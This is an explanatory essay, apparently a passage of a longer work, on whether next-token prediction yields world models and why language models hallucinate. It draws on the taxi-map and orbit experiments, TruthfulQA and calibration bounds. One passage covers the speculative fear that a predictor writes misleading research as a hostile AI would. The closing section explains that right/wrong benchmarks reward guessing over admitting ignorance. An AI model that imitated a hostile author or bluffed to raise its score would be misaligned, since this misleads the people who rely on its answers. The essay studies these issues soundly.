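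Allowing for recovery changes the result greatly. Suppose, using invented figures, that each token has a 1% chance of taking a correct text off track, and that each token after that has a 10% chance of bringing it back. In the long run, the text is on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. A defender of the formula could answer that LeCun's $e$ covers only errors that put a correct answer out of reach, so recovery is impossible by definition. But then $e$ excludes slips that the model later corrects, and nobody knows how big $e$ is or whether it stays constant through an answer.

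A third argument is that different mechanisms can give the same predictions, as with the table of sums and the rule for addition, and the training loss does not distinguish between them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* gives Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy as an example. It predicted where the Moon would appear in the sky, but it implied that the Moon is sometimes twice as close to Earth as at other times, and so should sometimes look twice as wide. Checking only the Moon's position in the sky would not have revealed this error.

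### A taxi model with an impossible map

In a 2024 paper, Keyon Vafa of Harvard and several co-authors looked for this kind of hidden fault in trained networks. They consider domains with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and prove that a model whose next-token predictions are always exactly right about what is legal has fully recovered the domain. But predictions that are nearly always right guarantee much less. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, an old result in computer science, states that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. They give an example of two boards in a version of Connect-4 that allow the same next moves and share roughly 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal sequences of 29 moves.

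The researchers therefore test longer continuations. For the taxi rides described below, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. The researchers pick a state and two different routes that lead to it, then check which continuations the model accepts after each route. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. It passes only if it accepts exactly the same continuations after both routes. The share of passes is its score on the same-state test, which the paper calls sequence compression.

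Another test uses pairs of different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the continuations that the model accepts from each. The model's recall is

$$\frac{|B \cap (A_1 \setminus A_2)|}{|B|}$$

or the fraction of the real differences that it reproduces.

For their main experiment, the researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned them into lists of compass directions on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They built three sets of routes. The first used the shortest path for each ride, the second used shortest paths on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set by next-token prediction. The best shortest-path model had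 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

The models performed very well by ordinary standards. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. The shortest-path model found the shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the models' activations in more than 90% of cases.

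| Trained on | Same-state test | Recall on different states | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The last four columns show results when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if a road were closed. The shortest-path model handled these detours badly. At a 1% replacement rate, nearly a third of its routes failed. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at most about a third of routes would include a detour at that rate, which means a single detour was usually enough to ruin the route. In LeCun's terms, $e$ was about 1 in 4,000 on ordinary routes and far higher after a detour. His formula wrongly treats $e$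 as a constant, but he was right to worry about how models perform in unfamiliar situations.

To see what map the random-walk model implied, the researchers had it write 6,400 routes and reconstructed a street plan from them. To be lenient, they added a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. The resulting plan still contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the plan reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. The model's mistakes were therefore not just random errors in following an accurate map.

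The shortest-path results are a slightly unfair test of map knowledge, because the training data leaves out legal but wasteful turns and training therefore pushed their probability down. The random-walk model gives better evidence. It did far better on both tests and under detours, though it still failed the same-state test half the time. Longer training also helps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary next-token model scored 0.65 on the same-state test and completed 85% of routes when three turns in four were detours. Training the network to also predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. So part of the original failure came from too little training, but the model's map still had faults even when it predicted legal turns almost perfectly.

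Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello-GPT, the network in which researchers had used probes to read an internal board. The version trained on random games passed both tests and handled forced moves, but the version trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts play only a narrow range of moves, much as taxi drivers rarely take pointless turns.

They also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the same-state test. The best score was 0.53, from a Qwen model with 110 billion weights. These models are now more than two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that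 large networks can also solve a task without reliably tracking its state.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and falling apples. In their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to make Kepler's predictions would arrive at anything like Newton's law.

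The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, with up to ten planets each and stars of between half and five times the Sun's mass. Two tokens gave each planet's position, one per coordinate, with 7,000 possible values for each. A transformer with 109 million weights trained on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that planets stay where they are.

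The next step was fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a small set of examples for a new task. The new task was to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all, and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2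 + 1/m_1)$.

As a control, the researchers used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. It recovered Newton's law every time. The control had an easier task than the network, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the star is much heavier, so the network could not have inferred $m_1$ from the positions. The researchers partly compensated by including two known forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so a network that had learned the inverse-square rule should have been able to work out the other forces.

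The paper's more general test, also run on the five-position walker, uses random labels for states. Let $m_D(x)$ be the label the network gives to sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on a random set of labelled examples $D$. The network's score for respecting state is the probability that $m_D(x) = m_D(x')$ when $x$ and $x'$ lead to the same state. Its score for distinguishing state is one minus that probability when they lead to different states. The researchers need both scores because a network that gives every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

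On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer of the same design with no game training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the network rely more on the board.

The researchers suspected that the transformer grouped boards by their legal next moves, so they split the score for distinguishing boards according to whether those moves differed. The transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. All five network designs showed a gap in this direction, on both Othello and the walker. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often produced incorrect boards that had exactly the right legal moves. We would expect this pattern if the networks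 learned mainly what they needed to predict the next token.

Another result in the same paper is more favourable to the networks. When the researchers fine-tuned the Othello transformer to report which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without game training. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a lot about the board that helped it answer a new question. The random-label scores don't seem to reflect some of this knowledge, although networks with better scores tended to do better on new tasks.

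The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the other forces. In the prompt, the researchers explained that the planet was orbiting a sun but called the force an "outcome". Most of the predictions were poor.

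All three models could have recited Newton's law, so they failed either to recognise when to use it or to carry out the arithmetic 440 times. In the sample prompt, the outcome multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212 at both of the first two labelled points, and anyone who tried that product could fill in all the missing values. But the test had only five problems, in an awkward format, and the models are from 2025. The results are better evidence that knowing a law and applying it unprompted are different abilities than of what today's models can do.

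### Two replies to the orbit experiment

The first reply is that the problem lies in how Vafa and colleagues set up the data. In their scheme, positions 10.00 and 10.02 are two different tokens that start training with unrelated random vectors. The network has to learn that they are neighbours before it has much chance of learning a law based on distance. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe for position reached an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

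Small experiments on sine waves showed that finer grids need much more data. The fitted law implies that ten times as many possible values require about fourteen times as many training tokens for an equally good map. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided this problem, but the network's small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, a plain example of LeCun's compounding error. A simple fix was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own inaccuracies. With the right amount of noise, it beat the token version at every dataset size tested.

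Yet the network still didn't learn Newton's law. With the last 100 positions available, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In effect it had become Kepler. Liu and colleagues then limited it to the last two positions. Under Newton's laws, if $\vec r_t$ is the current position, $\vec a_t$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ a short time step, then

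$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

so two positions and the acceleration are enough to find the next position. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, and the network switched. The probe for force rose to about 0.999, and the probes for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but the result is limited. The same formula makes the acceleration a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe should find it in almost any network that predicts the next position accurately and keeps its two input positions available. The method also relies on every star in the data having the same mass. Two positions determine a planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull, so a network would need at least a third position to handle the stars of varying mass that Vafa and colleagues used.

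Liu and colleagues concede that the Newtonian version doesn't emerge by default. They also found that the ellipse-fitting network makes better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise, so ordinary training would favour it. This matters little for planets, but a network that continues ellipses would go wrong as soon as a spacecraft fired its engine, whereas one that computes forces would need just one extra term.

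The other reply is that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read the force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had changed the later layers most and made the planet's speed and distance, though not the star's mass, harder to read from them. The researchers attribute the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could lower its loss with crude features that worked for that mass.

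Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network appear to have already learned something it had not. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks learned to predict well, and probes on the unaltered networks found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. Fully fine-tuning one of them still gave a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned the quantity from the test's own examples during fine-tuning.

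The narrow data explains the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't obviously explain the five nonsensical laws, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied stars. The probe also didn't recover Newton's law. Its readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them was $1/r^2$ plus a leftover term, whereas the real law multiplies $1/r^2$ by the masses. Internò and colleagues accept that the network encodes the physics only approximately. They also show that, for laws that aren't too curved, a network with a low prediction error must contain such quantities in a form a linear probe can read, so a high probe score partly follows from the network's accuracy in predicting orbits.

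The two sides are also measuring different things. A probe tests whether a network contains information that the researcher already knows to look for. Fine-tuning tests what the network does with a new task and a few examples, which is closer to how a scientist would use it. The orbit network probably contained a rough representation of the force that ordinary fine-tuning failed to use. That would be little help to a scientist hoping to discover an unknown law.

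### From small networks to large language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks with no more than 1.5 billion weights, each trained on a single narrow domain. Commercial models are far larger and learn from text on a wide range of subjects, including many explanations of Newton's law. A more relevant test for such models is to predict how a situation described in words will change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Word to World*, using five simulated environments: household chores, school science experiments, text adventure games, an online shop and a collection of software tools. The model reads what has happened so far and the latest action, such as opening a drawer, then predicts the environment's response. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the actual response.

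| Model | Household | Science | Adventure games | Shop | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35 | 13 | 9 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67 | 49 | 44 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65 | 57 | 18 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77 | 73 | 49 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 71 | 79 | 49 |

The low scores without examples partly reflect the demand for exact wording. GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned much science from three examples, so much of its rise from 13% to 49% probably came from learning the format. The important result is in the last row, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model. The researchers fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of recorded episodes only to predict the environment's next response, and it was almost always right in the two most regular environments.

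The taxi models also had high next-step accuracy, so Li and colleagues checked longer sequences too. They let an AI agent complete a task inside the model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment and divided the success rate by the agent's usual success rate. The average ratio was 0.96 for household chores, 0.91 for science and 0.92 for adventure games. The household simulation also worked well with new layouts and room types. These results count against a simple version of the compounding-error argument, and they show that next-token training can teach a model how a world changes if the data cover it well enough. However, the household and science simulations started with a full description of the hidden state, such as what was inside a closed drawer, so the model had to update the state but did not have to infer it.

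The simulation was again less reliable when agents behaved differently from those in the training data. In one science experiment, the researchers trained it only on episodes by GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which got into situations that GPT-4o avoided, the ratio was 0.49. Replacing part of the data with episodes by other agents, without increasing the total, raised it to 0.81. Training on random walks had improved the taxi model in much the same way. Neither of the study's measures tests whether two histories that lead to the same state get the same continuations, so the simulation could still have flaws like those in the taxi model's map in parts of these worlds that agents seldom visit.

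Actions planned in the simulated shop transferred worst, with an average ratio of 0.67, because the model had to invent the search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model had learned how shopping on the site works, but it couldn't infer which products the shop had in stock.

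## The view that a good predictor of text will still state falsehoods

The shop simulation failed because its training data didn't determine what the shop had in stock. Training data leaves many other facts undetermined too, which limits even an excellent predictor. A more basic problem, seen in the ulcer example, is that a network that predicts people's writing well must also predict their mistakes. A network could therefore have the accurate picture of the world that Sutskever expected and still make false statements when it continues text the way people would.

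### Predicting what people write

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability in the model's training text, and distinguished it from an ordinary mistake. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, made an ordinary mistake when it was asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. A better predictor should get this right. The largest version of GPT-3 also said that smashing a mirror will bring you seven years of bad luck. A better predictor might well give the same answer, because people often write it.

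Lin and colleagues tested this view with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if they were imitating people more accurately. The test was partly biased against GPT-3, because for about half of the questions, Lin and colleagues had first removed those it consistently answered correctly. The scores are also out of date. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

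Superstitions about mirrors are fairly easy to correct because plenty of other text contradicts them. Errors in the scientific literature are harder to correct when nobody has written a correction. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time (the power) and wrongly report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses (the false-positive rate). Journals publish only the positive results.

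| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Positive result, published | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Negative result, unpublished | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Of the 125 published claims, 45 (36%) are false, although nobody cheated or made a mistake in the analysis. If a perfect predictor of this literature writes new abstracts of the same kind, 36% of them will also report something false. This would happen even if the predictor could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones, because journals publish false findings too, and it must assign them probability in proportion to how often they appear.

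A natural reply is that such a predictor may be able to tell which claims hold up, and that users can steer it towards those. The example supports this. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. With a standard test that has 80% power, about 50 of the 80 true findings would have a p-value below 0.005, but only 4 or 5 of the 45 false ones would. About 8% of the papers with such low p-values are therefore wrong, compared with 57% of the rest. Training somewhat favours learning the difference, because later papers report which findings other laboratories could reproduce, and a network that can spot unreliable results will predict those papers better.

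If other laboratories repeated all 125 studies with the same power and false-positive rate, about 64 true findings and 2 false ones would replicate. A prompt that made the network write like a review of replicated findings would then produce false claims only about 3% of the time, with no change to the network. So the imitation argument shows that a user has to get the model to predict the right kind of text, not that a predictor has no information about what is true.

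Lin and colleagues tried to steer GPT-3 by changing its prompt. This had a large effect on how often the model avoided false statements, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. The better prompt mainly made the model more cautious.

### Choosing an author to predict

Some AI researchers call a base model a simulator because it has learned a rule for continuing text and applies it to the situation the prompt sets up, much as the laws of physics apply to whatever objects are present. The same network can write as a careful chemist or as a man who thinks the Moon landings were faked. The network is neither character, and the training loss does not favor the one who is right.

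*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how someone could use a very capable predictor of this kind. It compares the training data to pictures from a camera. Events in the world lead people to write things, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. The model predicts what this camera will show next. In a prompt, the user specifies words that the camera has already shown, and the model infers what situation would have produced them.

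A user can't simply specify that a claim is true, but can only supply text that makes its truth more likely, such as a journal's name, a later endorsement by other experts or a report of a successful replication. Someone could fake any of these, and a good predictor will allow for that possibility.

Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which refers to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution, which was a sensible guess about what an article with that title would say. They then presented the article as a technical report from a well-known research group. This time the model announced a full solution and began to outline one. The change of author had an effect, but all they could be sure of getting was an article that claimed to solve the problem. (GPT-3.5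 had also been through post-training, so it was not a pure predictor.)

A more ambitious idea is to give the model the heading of a paper from a leading journal, dated 2050, and let it write the rest. To predict that paper perfectly, the model would have to work out what scientists will have discovered by then.

The first difficulty is that no training text comes from the future. If a page is dated 2050, the most likely explanation is that somebody wrote it years earlier as fiction. GPT-3.5 seemed to treat such pages roughly this way, and tended to use "today" for the actual present even when told otherwise. A related model often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The evidence is messy, because the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in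 New York in July.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling every training document with its real date and web address, so that a user can later prompt the model with a future date and the address of a reliable source. Developers could also train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always has to predict later text from earlier text. Either method might get the model to predict what a real paper from 2050 would say. But with either method, a model that can't infer the measurements such a paper would report will still fill the results section with plausible numbers.

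The other difficulty is that the model may predict what an AI would write rather than what a human would. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was almost certainly played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 almost certainly involved a computer. Similarly, a request for research far better than people normally produce makes it more likely that the author is an AI. GPT-3.5 ended one sample article about the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer".

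Their main fear is that a model might predict that a text's most likely author is a powerful AI with hostile aims, and then write the misleading research that such an AI would publish. The model wouldn't need to be that powerful, just as a person of ordinary ability can do harm by imitating a skilled fraudster. This fear is speculative, and the "AI writer" line is weak support for it because post-training may have taught GPT-3.5 to describe itself as an AI. A milder version of the worry needs fewer assumptions. As AI-written papers accumulate online, a model that predicts them well will also predict their typical errors.

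Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes coming to see ChatGPT as still a simulator after post-training, now playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant, rather than as something that just answers questions. If this is right, ChatGPT's answers are predictions of what such an assistant would write. An honest assistant doesn't repeat superstitions about mirrors, so choosing this character removes many imitative falsehoods, but it can't supply facts the network never learned. A well-informed assistant would know a given person's birthday, while a network that never learned it can still predict that the answer will be a date, and so may give a wrong one.

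### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) ruled out imitation of false text as a cause of error by assuming that everything in the training data is true. They considered statements that follow no rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. Predicted probabilities work well for a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this sort will nearly always write false ones.

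How often a good predictor states falsehoods depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that a statement drawn from the true distribution is absent from the training data. Nobody can measure this probability directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates it by the fraction of training statements that appear exactly once.

To see why this works, we can imagine a collection of 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 200 appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the collection doesn't contain it. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the one removed, so it has about a 20% chance of being new. Even if the model has memorised all 200 of the birthdays that appear once, they indicate how many others the collection has missed.

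About 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates will be about people whose birthdays it never saw, so it has to guess the dates. With 365 possible dates, nearly all of these guesses will be wrong.

### From judging statements to generating them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derived this result from a more general one, which compares writing a statement with judging one. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. In the is-it-valid problem, a classifier has to tell valid texts from errors. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$.

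Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the fraction of test items that it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the fraction of the model's own output that is false. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

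Here $\delta$, a measure of one kind of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their share of real text.

The proof limits the classifier's two kinds of error separately. Each half of the test counts equally, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of valid text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the probability that the model gives to those errors. The share of valid text it rejects is at most $\delta$ more than the probability that the model gives to all rejected texts, which include both errors and valid texts. Each rejected valid text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these limits gives the bound.

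A made-up example shows how tight the bound can be. A source mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining fifth of its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, so each statement gets 1/365,000. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects every statement about these people, including the 200 true ones.

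It has therefore rejected a fifth of the valid texts and accepted no errors, so it is wrong on 10% of the test. The model is calibrated at this cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero and the lower bound on the false share of its output is 2 × 10% − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The actual share is 19.95%.

The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays it has learned. Its output would then all be true, but $\delta$ would rise to 0.2, because the model would assign all its probability to statements that make up only 80% of the real text. It would also be a very poor predictor, because its loss on the first new birthday would be $-\log 0$, which is infinite.

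Ordinary training works against even a mild version of this because, as Nakkiran and colleagues argued, it should find any simple shift of probability that lowers the loss. Here the shift is to scale the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together, and Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss under that rescaling. A network flexible enough to make the adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$. Calibration forces errors here because a model whose probabilities match the text has to give some probability to birthdays that it doesn't know.

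They also prove a more realistic version, in which the model answers questions and may say it doesn't know. If 20% of the training examples are birthday questions that are answered only once in the data, they conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts several corrections, which are large unless there is a lot of data. With a million training examples, it guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, minus any miscalibration. With 100 million, the figure is 18%. They also describe a calibrated model that errs only about 20% of the time, so the bound can't be much higher.

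These figures apply when questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when users ask a different mix of questions. They are probably right about people who ask about their own relatives, but someone who mostly asks about Einstein would see far fewer errors.

### Where the bound has little force

The inequality holds for every kind of statement, but it is useful only when $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is large. If a learnable rule separates valid texts from errors, as in spelling or comparing two numbers, a good model can easily tell them apart, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero. Facts that the training data repeats many times, such as the capitals of countries, are also easy to classify, even without a rule.

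Kalai and Vempala point out that this argument does not explain some notorious hallucinations, such as invented references. Publishers, authors and search engines all list the titles of academic papers, so most titles should appear many times in the training data. Inventing references is therefore not statistically necessary. A model that invents them may lack the capacity to store all the titles, and looking them up in a database should help.

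Models also make mistakes on questions whose answers follow a rule, for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, its answer was always two or three. The model processes the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", which hides the individual letters. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Spelling things out wouldn't help with an unknown birthday, though.

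Some researchers go further and argue that every language model must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the theory of computation to argue that every model gets some questions wrong, but their central proofs don't let the model decline to answer, and they give no error rate for ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues counter that a program with a calculator and a database of fixed questions would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program isn't calibrated in their sense and would be useless at predicting text. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

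### Saying something new

Giving up calibration might therefore seem to solve the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, investigated whether a model can do this and still say anything new. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. The source of the data can produce at most $K$ different statements, and these count as the facts. Let $|U|$ be the number of possible statements that the training data doesn't contain. If all of those are equally likely to be facts, then a model that innovates also gives some probability to falsehoods, with probability at least

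$$1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

At most $K$ of the unseen statements are facts, and all of them are equally likely to be, so each has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. Any particular new statement the model might make is therefore almost certainly false. Spreading probability over many unseen statements doesn't help, because nearly all of them are false, and neither does concentrating it on one, because the model has no way to pick a true one.

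Another of their theorems implies that if a source has a million facts and there are a trillion unseen statements, then with 99% certainty at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. This result doesn't depend on calibration, and collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the model keeps producing new statements.

The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays and lunches but wrong for arithmetic. "48,213 + 7,094 = 55,307" and "48,213 + 7,094 = 55,308" may both be missing from a model's training data, but anyone who can add knows which one is true.

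Das and Srivastava also prove a version with a weaker assumption, that an unseen statement may be up to $r$ times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee then falls to $1 - rK/|U|$. Suppose one unseen statement in a million is true. If a model has learned a rule that identifies the true ones with certainty, $r$ has to be a million and the guarantee drops to zero, so the theorem doesn't constrain the model. A mathematical proof, like the rule for addition, can establish with certainty a statement that nobody has written before.

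Lawful science is similar, though rarely so clear-cut. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained could predict orbits in new solar systems because planets follow regular paths, so their past positions make some next positions far more likely than others. In biology or psychology, a model may have only partial knowledge. If one candidate result in a thousand is true and the model can raise its chance of picking a true one to a half, then $r$ is 500. The theorem still gives an even chance that the model hallucinates, but this is a much weaker warning. The risk then depends on how much of the relevant rule the model has learned, which is the subject of the dispute about world models. Tests on unpublished experiments can help to settle that, which a theorem about arbitrary facts can't do.

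Another problem is that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct new theorem that would never appear there counts as a hallucination. The 45 false findings in the earlier example would count as facts, since journals published them. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework has no other notion of truth.

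The experiments used n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the few words before it. One test repeated an experiment by Miao and Kearns with invented records of people's names, birthdays, degrees and jobs. Every new record the models produced was false. The other test used models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four language models judged whether each new text could be a review, and the share of the models' output that failed rose and fell with the share that was new.

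This is what the theorem predicts, but the tests were unlikely to contradict it. The records were arbitrary, and n-gram models are too simple to learn most rules. Many of their failures on the reviews were probably bad English rather than false claims. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a model that can do arithmetic or follow a physical argument. Das and Srivastava suggest that models could hallucinate less while still producing new statements if they learned from evaluations of their output.

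### Why post-training can keep guessing alive

Post-training could in principle teach a model to stay silent when it would only be guessing. The model often has some information about whether it is guessing. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations using only the model itself, for example from its internal activations or its answers to follow-up questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how people score them.

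Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. However unsure the model is, guessing can't lower its score. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth gives some credit for expressing uncertainty, but may still rate such an answer below one that contains invented details.

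Right/wrong scoring looks only at a model's final answer, so a model that is 5% sure gets the same credit for a correct answer as one that is 99% sure. Reinforcement learning has the same defect when it rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for either errors or declining to answer. The training loss for next-token prediction doesn't have this defect, because it is a strictly proper scoring rule.

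Many human exams deal with this by taking off points for mistakes. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen level of confidence. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 90% chance of being correct.

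| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, right/wrong | Expected score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two equally knowledgeable models might take a 100-question test. On 60 of the questions, their best answer has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other 40 it has a 20% chance. One model answers everything and averages 65 right and 35 wrong. The other declines the 40 hard questions and averages 57 right and 3 wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the guesser first, 65 to 57. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, the cautious model averages 30 points and the guesser −250.

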